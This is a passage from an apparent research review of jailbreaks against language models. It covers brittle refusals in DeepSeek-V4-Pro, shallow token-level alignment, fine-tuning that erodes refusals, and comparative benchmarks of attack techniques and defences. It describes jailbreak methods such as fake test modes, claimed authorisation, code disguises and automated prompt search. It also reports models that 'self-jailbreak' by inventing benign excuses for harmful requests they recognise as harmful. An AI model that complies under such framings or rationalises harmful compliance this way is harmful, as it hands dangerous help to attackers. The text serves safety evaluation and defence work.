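DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the clearest recent case of brittle refusals. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested it for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, using requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request, but each of three attacks succeeded on at least 98% of requests in every domain.

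One of the three jailbreaks claimed that the model was in an unrestricted test mode, like the developer-mode prompts of 2023. Someone had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted it on social media, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Another invented a user with special authorisation. Both are claims of permission more than role-play in the strict sense, though DAN and many other persona prompts contain the same claim. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, unlike the cases Souly and colleagues found in older studies, where models complied but gave answers of little use.

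Struppek and colleagues also measured how often V4-Pro complied with direct requests, so their result shows that nearly all of the harm came from the reframing. The 94% for R1-0528 can't be interpreted this way because it lacks that baseline. A buyer who tested V4-Pro only with plain requests would have found nothing wrong with it.

#### Safety in the first few words

One explanation for this brittleness is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) developed it by studying Gemma and Llama-2 models from before and after alignment. The argument is easiest to see in the probability of a whole harmful answer $a$ of $n$ tokens, split after the first $k$:

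$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) + \sum_{t=k+1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt and $a_{<t}$ is the tokens before $a_t$. Suppose safety training makes the first sum very low and hardly changes the second. The harmful answer as a whole is then very unlikely, so direct requests fail. But if something makes a compliant opening likely, only the second sum matters, and after that opening the model behaves much as it did before safety training.

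A persona can give the model a way to begin its answer other than with a refusal. The answer may open with the character's name, a greeting in the character's voice or the first line of a scene, and none of these leads naturally into a refusal.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested whether training can affect later parts of an answer. It measured how strongly training suppressed each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe answers. Training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. The models trained in stages also better resisted attacks that insert the first words of a harmful answer, as the explanation predicts.

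A model's activations also seem to carry information about harm after it has started to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into partly written answers. The activations at that marker separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and did so better later in the answer. The signal was much weaker at the answer's ordinary words. A model well into a harmful scene may therefore still have the information it needs to stop but not use it.

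The first few words of an answer can't fully explain how role-play works, though. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' personas removed nearly every refusal but hardly changed the ASR. If a compliant opening were enough, most of those answers should have been harmful. The explanation fits inserted openings best, and it probably fits personas that dictate how an answer starts better than ones that only describe a personality.

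### Refusals that later training wore away

Developers and users often fine-tune a model after its safety training, for example to make it better at playing a character. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) measured the effect on refusals by fine-tuning 95 models, each for a different role. Their average role-playing score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, and their average safety score on AdvBench fell from 98.5 to 74.8. The drop in safety varied with the character's traits, which makes it hard to apply one safeguard to all the models.

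In these models the persona is in the weights, so users of a character app built on one would not have to write a persona prompt and might get a harmful answer without attempting a jailbreak.

#### A drunk persona, prompted and trained

Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026), in *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, compared a persona in the prompt with the same persona trained into the model. They used three methods to make five models write like drunk people: asking for it in the prompt, fine-tuning on about 57,000 messages from a Reddit forum and a website that collects late-night texts, and using reinforcement learning to reward drunk-sounding output. They selected the messages for sounding drunk, not for harmful content.

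*"Drunk" AI is terrible at keeping secrets* (Markovic, 2026), a September press article on the results, reports that GPT-4 complied with 21% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench when prompted to act drunk, while Mistral complied with 90%. After fine-tuning, GPT-4 complied with 41%.

The Mistral figure is weaker evidence for the effect of the drunk persona than it seems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B refused only 38% of harmful JailbreakBench requests when asked plainly. If the drunk study used a similar model, many of its successes may not have needed the persona. On GPT-4, fine-tuning on sober text might have produced part of the rise from 21% to 41%, since, as Shetty and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

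A second test gives a clearer baseline, although it concerns privacy rather than jailbreaks. The researchers described situations in which someone had shared a secret in confidence, and asked whether it was acceptable to pass it on. The original GPT-4 approved in 6% of cases, compared with 54% when the prompt included the drunk persona and 75% after fine-tuning. The prompt alone was therefore enough to produce most of the increase.

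Defences that rephrase the request or change how it is split into tokens also had less effect on the fine-tuned models. That makes sense, because rewording a prompt can remove a persona written in it but not one the model has learned.

#### Models that supply their own excuse

Fine-tuning can wear refusals away even when it has nothing to do with characters. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open-weight models that other developers had trained to reason through mathematics, science or coding problems before answering. On the StrongREJECT requests, asked directly, the original models had an ASR below 5%. After reasoning training it was between 60% and 95%. (The cutoff for a harmful answer was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so some of these answers may have been only slightly harmful.)

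The written reasoning shows how some of the refusals disappeared. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, a model might reason that the user was probably a security professional testing the shop's defences. In other cases it decided that the question was hypothetical or for a story. No user had mentioned any of this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it occurred in 20% to 60% of the successes, depending on the model. They did not find phrases typical of this reasoning, such as "maybe the user" or "fiction", in one model's published training data.

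The models could still identify harmful requests. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal, followed by an excuse for complying.

To test whether the excuses made a model more likely to comply, Yong and Bach paused it at 102 sentences containing an excuse and regenerated each sentence until the excuse was gone. They then compared the model's activations before and after each version. The original sentences raised a measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements barely changed either measure. When the researchers artificially raised perceived harm after an excuse, refusals became more common again.

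Users write many role-play prompts to supply these excuses, so such prompts should add little on these models. The models already answer most direct requests, which makes them similar to a model that never learned to refuse. A persona can have more effect in the early stages of erosion, because a model that has lost a quarter of its refusals still has most of them for the persona to remove. If training has also made the remaining refusals easier to break, a test of direct requests would not show it.

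### What made other models harder to jailbreak

Developers have strengthened their models mainly by training them on known jailbreaks, training them to reason about their rules before answering, and adding classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Few published results separate role-play from other techniques, and even fewer report how often models now refuse legitimate requests for fiction.

#### Training on known jailbreaks

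The most direct fix is to add known jailbreaks, paired with refusals, to the safety training. This probably explains why Claude v1.3 resisted the popular role-plays of 2023.

Training can help a model resist more than a few well-known jailbreak prompts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new robustness training in the model itself, and says elsewhere that the improvement extends to longer exchanges. The 91.5% covers a whole set of cyber jailbreaks, so the refusal rate for role-play alone could be different. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2026 that its automated testing had found universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work on many different requests. It said it had improved its safeguards' coverage of them.

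Most jailbreaks closely resemble harmless prompts for games and stories, so a model that learns to refuse the jailbreaks can easily learn to refuse the harmless prompts too, unless its training also includes harmless role-play that it should go along with. Claude v1.3 showed signs of this when it failed a harmless question under two of the role-plays, but that result doesn't show how often a current model refuses ordinary fiction.

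This repair also depends on the developer making it. The jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues took from social media had been public since the previous DeepSeek model, so DeepSeek either had not trained V4-Pro to refuse it or had tried and failed.

#### Reasoning about the rules first

Guan and colleagues described deliberative alignment in 2024, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Each training example contains a request, a chain of reasoning that applies the relevant rule to it, and a decision. In principle, this should work well against role-play, because a model that reasons about what its answer would enable outside the story should reach the same decision whichever character is supposed to be speaking.

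Yong and Bach tested a small version of this as a fix for self-jailbreaking. They mixed reasoning examples based on AI companies' usage policies into the 1,000 science and puzzle problems used to train one of the affected models. With as few as 50 of these examples, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, and its scores in mathematics and science held up. Those scores don't show whether it also began to refuse harmless stories.

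The fix worked more by making the model less compliant than by removing self-jailbreaking sentences from its reasoning. About 37% of its safe answers still had such sentences in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway.

That should help somewhat against a user who makes the same arguments, but Yong and Bach cite several attacks that still work on models with safety-reasoning training. o1-preview showed one way this can happen when it answered the past-tense requests, often after noting that they might be harmful. Reasoning can help a model recognize a harmful request behind a framing, but it can also lead the model to accept the framing. This may be especially likely with fiction, because most requests for fiction are harmless.

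#### Classifiers around the model

An output classifier should be hard to fool with role-play alone, because it does not play the character itself, and a persona can change how the model writes without changing whether the answer contains working instructions. The classifier can still fail as judges do, for instance by missing real instructions inside a character's dialogue.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026. A jailbreak then led to US export controls on the model, which returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This is a strong result against one known technique, but it does not measure how well the classifier would block other techniques.

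Anthropic also drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks because no common standard existed. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and SecurityBrief UK reports that its four measures include how much capability a jailbreak unlocks and how broad that gain is. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which does not rule out less serious ones.

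The safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both correct blocks and mistakes. Fable 5.1's classifiers made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

Safeguards can also lower performance on ordinary tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 has more safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

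None of these figures measures how often fiction is refused. Fable's classifiers mainly target cybersecurity and biology, so a novelist writing about a murder or a war probably triggers them less often than a programmer does. A thriller that includes a working exploit would be more likely to trigger them, and blocking it might be right. Training the model itself to be more cautious with role-play seems more likely to affect ordinary stories, because it targets the fictional framing as well as the technical content.

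### Robust models and robust services

If a hosted service simply blocks whatever its filters catch, then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{service}} = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filters miss it} \mid \text{model complies})$$

Suppose a persona gets harmful answers from a model for 60% of requests, and the service's filters miss 5% of those answers. The service then has an attack success rate (ASR) of 3%. An unfiltered model that complied with 3% of requests would have the same ASR. The two services look equally safe from outside, but if both models' weights became public, the persona would work 20 times as often on the first model.

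CAISI makes the same distinction between model-level safeguards, which a model learns in training, and system-level safeguards, such as classifiers. In the safeguard tests for its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched on, as they are for the public. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them with no added filters, as someone hosting them privately would. The tests are a fair comparison of what a user of each can obtain, but not of how well the developers trained their models to refuse. CAISI notes that the Chinese models might have done differently through their developers' own services.

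A better experiment would be to run the same persona prompts on Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The results would show how much of Fable's resistance in those two areas comes from the added safeguards and how much from the model.

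The formula needs another term when a service does something other than block a flagged request. When a request triggers Fable 5's safeguards, a fallback model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and that answer could also be harmful. An attack can therefore succeed even when the main model and its classifier both work as intended. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of the 5.1 models came from the fallback model. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports an outside test, also found Opus 4.8 about twice as easy to jailbreak as Fable 5.

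OpenAI protects its models with trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of misuse, but the emphasis varies by model. For GPT-5.6, the company mostly improved the classifiers, including ones that read activations, while for Astra it focused more on strengthening the model's own refusals. It is also more conservative with accounts it considers higher risk, so two people could send Astra the same role-play and get different results.

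Protection also varies by subject within a single service. The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbreaking the models with the strongest safeguards took longer and more sophisticated attacks, but only for certain categories of malicious request. Companies concentrate their filters on the harms they consider most serious. For other requests, whether a role-play works still depends mainly on how well the model itself learned to refuse.

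## Side-by-side tests of many techniques

Published success rates depend so heavily on the set-up that several teams have rerun many techniques. Each team used the same models, requests and judge for every technique. This removes the largest sources of disagreement, but results still differ between tests. The technique with the highest average in one test ranks seventh on hosted models and tenth on open-weight models in another.

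An early side-by-side test, *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared 17 techniques but gave direct requests only one attempt. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 techniques with a framework called Security Cube, which also scores them on cost and consistency. Fang and colleagues ran the 30 techniques they had turned into working code, and Hong and colleagues ran 20 for the October 2026 version of their review.

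| Study | Techniques | Target models | Requests | Judge | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 17 | 8 | 160 on restricted topics | One judge | No defence stopped every technique |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 | 10, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200 from HarmBench | GPT-4o and Llama Guard, with people settling disagreements | Some newer models resist far better than older ones |
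| Fang and colleagues | 30 | 10, up to GPT-5.1 | AdvBench | GPT-4o | Success depends on the pairing of technique and model |
| Hong and colleagues | 20 | 11, up to GPT-5.2 | 100 from three collections | GPT-4.1-mini, reading only the answer | Families have no stable ranking |

Tests that use a shared protocol can still compare a technique that sends one prompt with techniques that try many, because they may leave each technique's own settings in place. Xu and colleagues kept the original settings and allowed multi-turn methods up to 20 turns, and Fang and colleagues also used each technique's defaults.

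### From papers to working code

Researchers have to program each technique before they can test it, and papers often leave out details. Fang and colleagues had AI agents write the code from the papers, with the original code as a reference for 22 of the 30 techniques. They then repeated one experiment from each paper, matching its model, requests and judge as closely as they could. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and the average difference, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points.

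The missing details can greatly affect the success rate. For five of the techniques, the agents worked once from the paper alone and once with both the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. For one multi-turn technique, the difference was almost 49 percentage points. Two teams that program the same technique from the same paper could therefore get very different results.

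Souly and colleagues had found that the techniques they tested usually scored well below the figures in the original papers. But they applied one stricter definition of success to every technique, while Fang and colleagues used each paper's own definition, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The published rates therefore seem mostly reproducible, at least by the papers' own standards.

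### One model, many success rates

Fang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate (ASR) of 29.5% over the 30 techniques on GPT-5.1, the newest model in their test. Few techniques scored near that average. Two variants of one technique reached 94% and 90%, while six techniques never succeeded. Those six include DeepInception, which uses nested fiction; TAP, which repeatedly revises its prompts; and AIM, a 2025 encoding method unrelated to the Jailbreak Chat role-play of the same name that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023.

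GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average success rate, at 9.1%. Half of the techniques failed on it every time. But one technique that makes the model reconstruct a scrambled request succeeded 82% of the time, and one that presents the request as the analysis of a crime report succeeded 51% of the time. GPT-3.5 was at the other extreme, with every technique succeeding at least 50% of the time.

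The 30 techniques do not include a direct request. This matters less than it would with other collections of requests, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered only 1% to 4% of plain AdvBench requests in other researchers' tests. For those two models, at least, most of the harmful answers must result from the techniques.

Fang and colleagues also grouped the techniques by how they package the request and averaged the results within each group. The groups contain very different numbers of techniques.

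| How the technique packages the request | Techniques | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Formal structure, such as code or equations | 3 | 66.0% |
| Context, such as a role, story or document | 11 | 60.1% |
| Rewording in ordinary language | 3 | 39.3% |

The six-point lead of formal structures over contexts is based on three techniques, and it would have disappeared if one of them had averaged 18 points less. Four of the eleven contextual techniques are multi-turn attacks, which is one reason the 60.1% isn't a success rate for role-play. DeepInception, the closest to plain role-play, succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4 when Fang and colleagues repeated the original experiment, compared with zero on GPT-5.1.

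Formal structures worked 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B. Fang and colleagues suggest that a commercial assistant has to handle code and specifications reliably, which attackers can exploit, while developers can tune a research model to refuse such input more readily. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and both models come from the same company.

The best way to search for a jailbreak prompt also depended on the model. Techniques that revise a prompt using the target's answers had the highest average success rate overall, at 60.3%. On GPT-4 they succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for techniques that try random variants. On GPT-5.1 they succeeded only 26.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for random variants, possibly because GPT-5.1's refusals give the attacker less information for revising the prompt.

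### Harm that a technique adds and harm that it removes

Hong and colleagues recorded the response to each request, both asked directly and with a technique applied. This let them separate induced harm, where a technique turned a safe response harmful, from suppression, where it turned a harmful response safe. The table shows averages over the 16 techniques in their test that need only black-box access.

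| Target model | Direct-request ASR | ASR with a technique | Induced harm | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 24.8% | 8.7% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 39.4% | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0% | 44.0% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 49.2% | 36.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 38.9% | 31.7% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

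The jailbreaks more than halved Ministral-8B's rate of harmful answers, probably because the model often could not do the rewritten task. In one case, it wrote a plan for a fraudulent charity when asked directly but returned an empty answer when the same request came as a programming puzzle. Ministral gave harmful answers to more than half of the direct requests, but it would rank as safer than GPT-4.1 if we compared only their rates of harmful answers under jailbreaks.

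The two numbers need to be separated because opposite changes can cancel out in the ASR. With the techniques applied to Llama-3.1-8B, about a fifth of the requests began to produce harmful responses and about a fifth stopped producing them, so its ASR fell by less than two points.

Suppression doesn't always mean that the model failed to understand. In one of the four examples that Hong and colleagues describe in detail, Phi-4 refused outright once the task included decoding. Misunderstanding is an even less plausible explanation for the results of their persuasion technique, which leaves the request in ordinary language. On the open-weight models, that technique suppressed 27.8% of requests and induced harm in only 3.6%. Perhaps the persuasive version asked for something milder, or the added argument made the models more likely to refuse.

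Hong and colleagues also compared the six hosted models with the five open-weight ones. The hosted models had a much lower direct-request ASR (10.3% against 36.0%) and much less suppression (4.2% against 20.3%), but almost the same induced harm (20.4% against 21.2%), a difference small enough to be chance. They conclude that answering direct harmful requests and giving in to jailbreaks are separate properties, and point out that the two groups also differ in size, training and the filters around the models.

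However, the hosted models first answered a larger share of requests safely, so jailbreaks had more safe answers to turn harmful. Dividing induced harm by that share gives about 23% for the hosted models and 33% for the open-weight ones. By that measure, the open-weight models were weaker against jailbreaks too.

These figures are less general because of how the requests were chosen. Hong and colleagues put 300 requests directly to 29 models, averaged the verdicts of seven judges, and kept the 50 requests that succeeded most often and the 50 that did so least often. The average success rate was 89.3% in the easier half and 46.4% even in the harder half. Yet in the main test, which used a different mix of models and a single judge, GPT-5.2 gave no harmful answer to any of the 100. The seven judges were probably much more lenient on average than the single judge, since at least one of them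 only checks for refusal phrases, and many of the easier requests probably have harmless answers.

### One technique can carry a whole family

Hong and colleagues sorted the 16 black-box techniques into four groups and checked how much each group's average ASR depended on individual techniques. On hosted models with defences in place, disguises had the highest average by 2.3 points, but fell 1.7 points behind without CodeChameleon, which hides the request in a coding task. On open-weight models, automated search led by 3.9 points, but trailed by 2.0 without GPTFUZZER, a program that varies ready-made jailbreak prompts.

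The results without defences follow the same pattern. The five disguises averaged 31.2% on hosted models, ahead of the 26.4% for techniques that split up the request or conceal its purpose. Without CodeChameleon, the other four disguises averaged 24.9%, below those techniques, so the disguises' lead reflects CodeChameleon more than the weakness they all exploit.

The success rate of a single technique can also depend on which model helps to carry it out. ABJAttack, which uses a second model to write role descriptions, succeeded on Qwen3-8B 61% of the time when the second model was Vicuna-13B, but only 27% of the time when Qwen wrote the descriptions itself. The rate was 44% with GPT-4o-mini and 42% with GPT-5.2. Vicuna is a much weaker model than GPT-5.2, but it never refused to help, while GPT-5.2 refused 14% of the time.

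The two GPT models had almost the same success rate but succeeded on different requests, with only 18 in common. An attacker who could use all four second models and needed only one to work would have succeeded on 88% of the requests, and a paper could technically report that figure as ABJAttack's success rate.

### The same technique in two tests

Xu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues tested several of the same techniques.

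| Technique | Xu and colleagues, 10 models | Hong and colleagues, hosted models | Hong and colleagues, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 32.2% | 27.5% |
| CodeAttack | 54.6% | 39.2% | 38.4% |
| GPTFUZZER | 52.2% | 43.0% | 84.6% |
| PAIR | 50.2% | 10.0% | 27.4% |
| Persuasion | 48.6% | 6.2% | 14.0% |
| FlipAttack | 41.5% | 33.8% | 53.0% |
| DrAttack | 25.6% | 17.2% | 20.0% |

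*Average ASR without defences.*

The tests use different models, requests and judges, so their scores are not comparable. The rankings also differ between tests, though they should be more stable than the scores. ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and puts it inside an ordinary-looking task, ranked first of the 13 techniques in Xu and colleagues' test. Persuasion did reasonably well in that test but ranked last in Hong and colleagues' test, where it did worse than asking directly.

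That result for persuasion is surprising, because persuasion raised the success rate so much in controlled experiments, and it may reflect one team's implementation. The PAIR result is also doubtful. PAIR averaged one query per request in Hong and colleagues' logs, so it may hardly have revised its prompts. Its ASR on hosted models was about the same as for direct requests.

Techniques that present the request as code did well in every test, more consistently than any other kind of technique, although GPT-OSS-120B is a clear exception. CodeAttack came fourth of 13 in Xu and colleagues' test. On the hosted models in Hong and colleagues' test, CodeChameleon came first of 16 and CodeAttack fifth. Formal structures also had the highest average of the three kinds of packaging in the table from Fang and colleagues' test.

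### Success and effort

Techniques that used more tokens did not reliably succeed more often. Xu and colleagues counted the tokens that each technique used on Llama-3-8B. CodeAttack used about 900 on average and PAIR about 74,000, but CodeAttack had the higher average ASR. ActorBreaker, a multi-turn method, used the most tokens of any black-box technique, about 82,000. Its average ASR of 61% was the second highest overall, and its ASR was at least 25% on every model.

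On the hosted models in Hong and colleagues' test, techniques that build prompts without a second model induced harm in 27.6% of requests, with one logged query each. Techniques that use a second model did so in 16.1% of requests, with an average of 3.7 queries.

Searching may pay off more against models that resist fixed prompts. On GPT-5.2 most fixed disguises had an ASR near zero, but GPTFUZZER reached 41.8%. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) points the same way. Three families of adaptive and persuasive techniques produced 94% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 97% of those of Fable 5, while six fixed transformations produced the rest. (A family's share of the successes also depends on how many attempts it got.)

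On Fable 5.1, however, persuasion with a single prompt succeeded in 7.63% of attempts, within one percentage point of TAP's full search. On the other two models it succeeded in 3.00% and 0.42%. These rates are low partly because the study divided successes by attempts instead of by requests, and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judges agreed.

A technique that works only some of the time takes more effort, because it needs more attempts. To measure consistency, Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts with each technique for 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of the outcomes, with success as 1 and failure as 0. The result is 0.5 if half of the prompts succeed and 0 if all ten succeed or all ten fail, so a low value can mean either reliable success or reliable failure. ReNeLLM, the technique with the highest ASR, averaged 0.44 and was the least consistent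 of the 13. On most of the questions, its success rate was not far from half, which is enough for anyone who can try again.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, propose a fairer way to compare attacks. They treat each attack as a search with a limited amount of computation, and measure how success grows with the number of arithmetic operations it uses. They test four kinds of attack: mathematical optimisation, having a model refine its own prompts, sampling many candidates and keeping the best, and genetic search, which recombines successful prompts.

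Unlike a single ASR, a curve of this kind can show that one technique leads on a small compute budget and another on a large one. It suits hand-written role-play less well. Sending a DAN prompt takes almost no compute, but users spent months rewriting it, and a count of arithmetic operations leaves out that work.

### Techniques against defences

Chu and colleagues tested their techniques against eight defences. No defence stopped every technique, but techniques that must start from an existing prompt performed poorly against them. This fits the history of DAN, since a hand-written prompt can succeed often and still be easy to block.

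GPTFUZZER also starts from existing prompts, but it was much more effective against defences in Hong and colleagues' test. With defences in place, its average ASR was 20.5% on hosted models, second only to CodeChameleon, and 47.5% on open-weight ones, the highest of the black-box techniques. The program searched for its prompts with the defence already running, so it could keep a variant that got through, whereas a fixed prompt from a website can't be adapted to the defence.

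The most effective defences in this test also did the most damage to ordinary use. A filter on the answers cut the average ASR on hosted models from 26.5% to 2.7% but lowered accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 61 percentage points. Some of that loss comes from the filter's crude design, which can block an answer merely because it contains no refusal phrase. SmoothLLM, which sends several slightly altered copies of each prompt, lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points, but it lowered the ASR by only four.

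PrimeGuard, which Hong and colleagues could run only on open-weight models, had the best balance between blocking attacks and preserving performance. It sends each request down a different path depending on its apparent risk. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 37.9% to 6.9%, but also lowered accuracy by four points on multiple-choice questions and by 10 to 12 points on tasks that require following detailed instructions. Another defence, which adds an optimised safety text to the prompt, raised the ASR by about three points according to the main judge, but had no clear effect according to a second judge.

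The defence that worked best for Xu and colleagues was a classifier that reads the model's activations. It cut the success of 11 of the 13 techniques by at least 96% on both models they tested. It was less effective against ActorBreaker, which uses long conversations, and against translated requests. ActorBreaker's success fell by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama, and the success of translated requests fell by 20% and 49%. A defence can therefore look nearly perfect in a test that leaves out long conversations and other languages.

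*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which studies combinations of defences, lists two more tests that, like *JailbreakRadar*, found no complete defence. PandaGuard covered 19 techniques and nine defences, and the other covered nine of each.

### Does role-play come first?

Role-play is often described as the most successful family of jailbreaks. The most direct support comes from *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a study of models that accept images as well as text. It compares techniques by their odds of success (successes divided by failures). The odds for role-play were 7.1 times those for telling the model to ignore its instructions. They were 2.2 times those for forbidding the usual wording of a refusal and for adding noise to the prompt, though the advantage over noise could be close to zero. Role-play probably also beat telling the model how to begin its answer, by a smaller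 margin.

In this comparison, role-play did better than four simple techniques. There were no separate categories for code, ciphers, persuasion or gradual escalation, which are the strongest alternatives to role-play in the other tests. A mixed group labelled "other" had higher odds than role-play, but the difference was too uncertain to rank it above role-play.

In Hong and colleagues' test of 16 techniques, DeepInception ranked third on open-weight models, with an ASR of 53.2%, and ninth on hosted models, with 19.5%. Those rates were 17 and nine percentage points higher, respectively, than the rates for direct requests. Kirch and colleagues' results were also mixed, with a role-play ranking first on Mistral but not on Qwen or Llama. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* can't be used to rank the families of techniques because it omits the results for one category of attack.

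Role-play's rank in this test depends on how broadly the term is defined. Under a narrow definition it would fall in the middle, since DeepInception is an average technique on hosted models. A broad definition would put it among the strongest families. It would include ABJAttack, which also gives the model a role to reason about and came second on hosted models with 45.2%. It might also include GPTFUZZER, which came fourth and starts from complete jailbreak prompts. If these resemble the ones on Jailbreak Chat, nearly all of them involve pretending.

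The claim may also stem partly from how common role-play is. Role-play dominated the prompts on Jailbreak Chat, and it produced the most successes in the classroom challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues ran, though it didn't have the highest success rate. Someone who collects successful jailbreaks will mostly find role-plays, even if other techniques succeed as often when people try them.

### Which models the tests cover

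Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. In Xu and colleagues' test, the average ASR was 16.8% for o1-mini, 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 59.2% for the much older GPT-3.5. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, released in late 2024 and 2025, averaged nearly 62%. Hong and colleagues found a similar gap. The ASR was 11% or less for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, but 49.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

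HarmBench has been public since early 2024, so developers may have trained newer models on its requests, which could make such results less reliable. To test this, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two older models on HarmBench. The models' average ASR fell by 28 points on HarmBench and by 26 on a new set of requests, so nearly all of the benefit of training on a public collection carries over to other requests. The older models were still easier to jailbreak than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But o1-mini's average ASR on the new requests was about 25%, so it was somewhat less safe than its HarmBench results suggested.

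A model with a low average attack success rate can still be very vulnerable to one technique, so a single number is a poor summary of its robustness. ReNeLLM succeeded 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% of the time on o1-mini, and CodeChameleon succeeded 68% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4. All three tests that report results for each model include examples like these.

The choice of techniques also matters here. GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5% in Fang and colleagues' test, while its successor GPT-5.2 averaged 4.7% in Hong and colleagues'. OpenAI may have improved the model, but Hong and colleagues also did not test the techniques that worked best on GPT-5.1, and relied more on methods from 2023 and 2024.

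Most of the models in these tests are now well behind the leading ones. None of the four large comparisons includes Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or their successors. The red-team study of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 covers newer models, but it includes only four families of technique, and only two of those were run on Fable 5.1.

The techniques also come mostly from academic research. Zhu and colleagues make this point about earlier work in general. They took most of their own 28 jailbreaks from people who had attacked deployed safeguards, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme and testers at the British and American government institutes. Nineteen of the 28 use ciphers to hide both the request and the answer, and some combine several techniques. The other nine include role-play. A model that resists every published technique in a side-by-side test may still be vulnerable to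 combinations like these.

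## What a persona prompt changes inside the model

Wei and colleagues' two causes, conflicting goals and gaps in safety training, describe how training leaves a model open to jailbreaks, but not what happens inside the model during one. For role-play, there are two main accounts of this. In the first, the fiction hides the harm, so the model processes the request much as it would a harmless one. In the second, the model still represents the request as harmful but has stopped playing the character that refuses.

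*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the second account, which describes a chatbot as a language model playing a part. Its pretraining text includes novels, screenplays and interviews, so a model that predicts this text well can continue the words of many kinds of speaker. If the conversation opens with a description of a helpful assistant, the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say. Later messages add to that description or overwrite it, so a user can get the model to play a part that its designers did not intend.

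Shanahan and colleagues add that the model never settles on one character in advance. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have an object in mind but hasn't picked one. It only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final reveal. In their view, "it is role-play all the way down", so a jailbreak shows that the model can produce disagreeable characters, as one would expect from its training text, and doesn't expose a true self behind the assistant.

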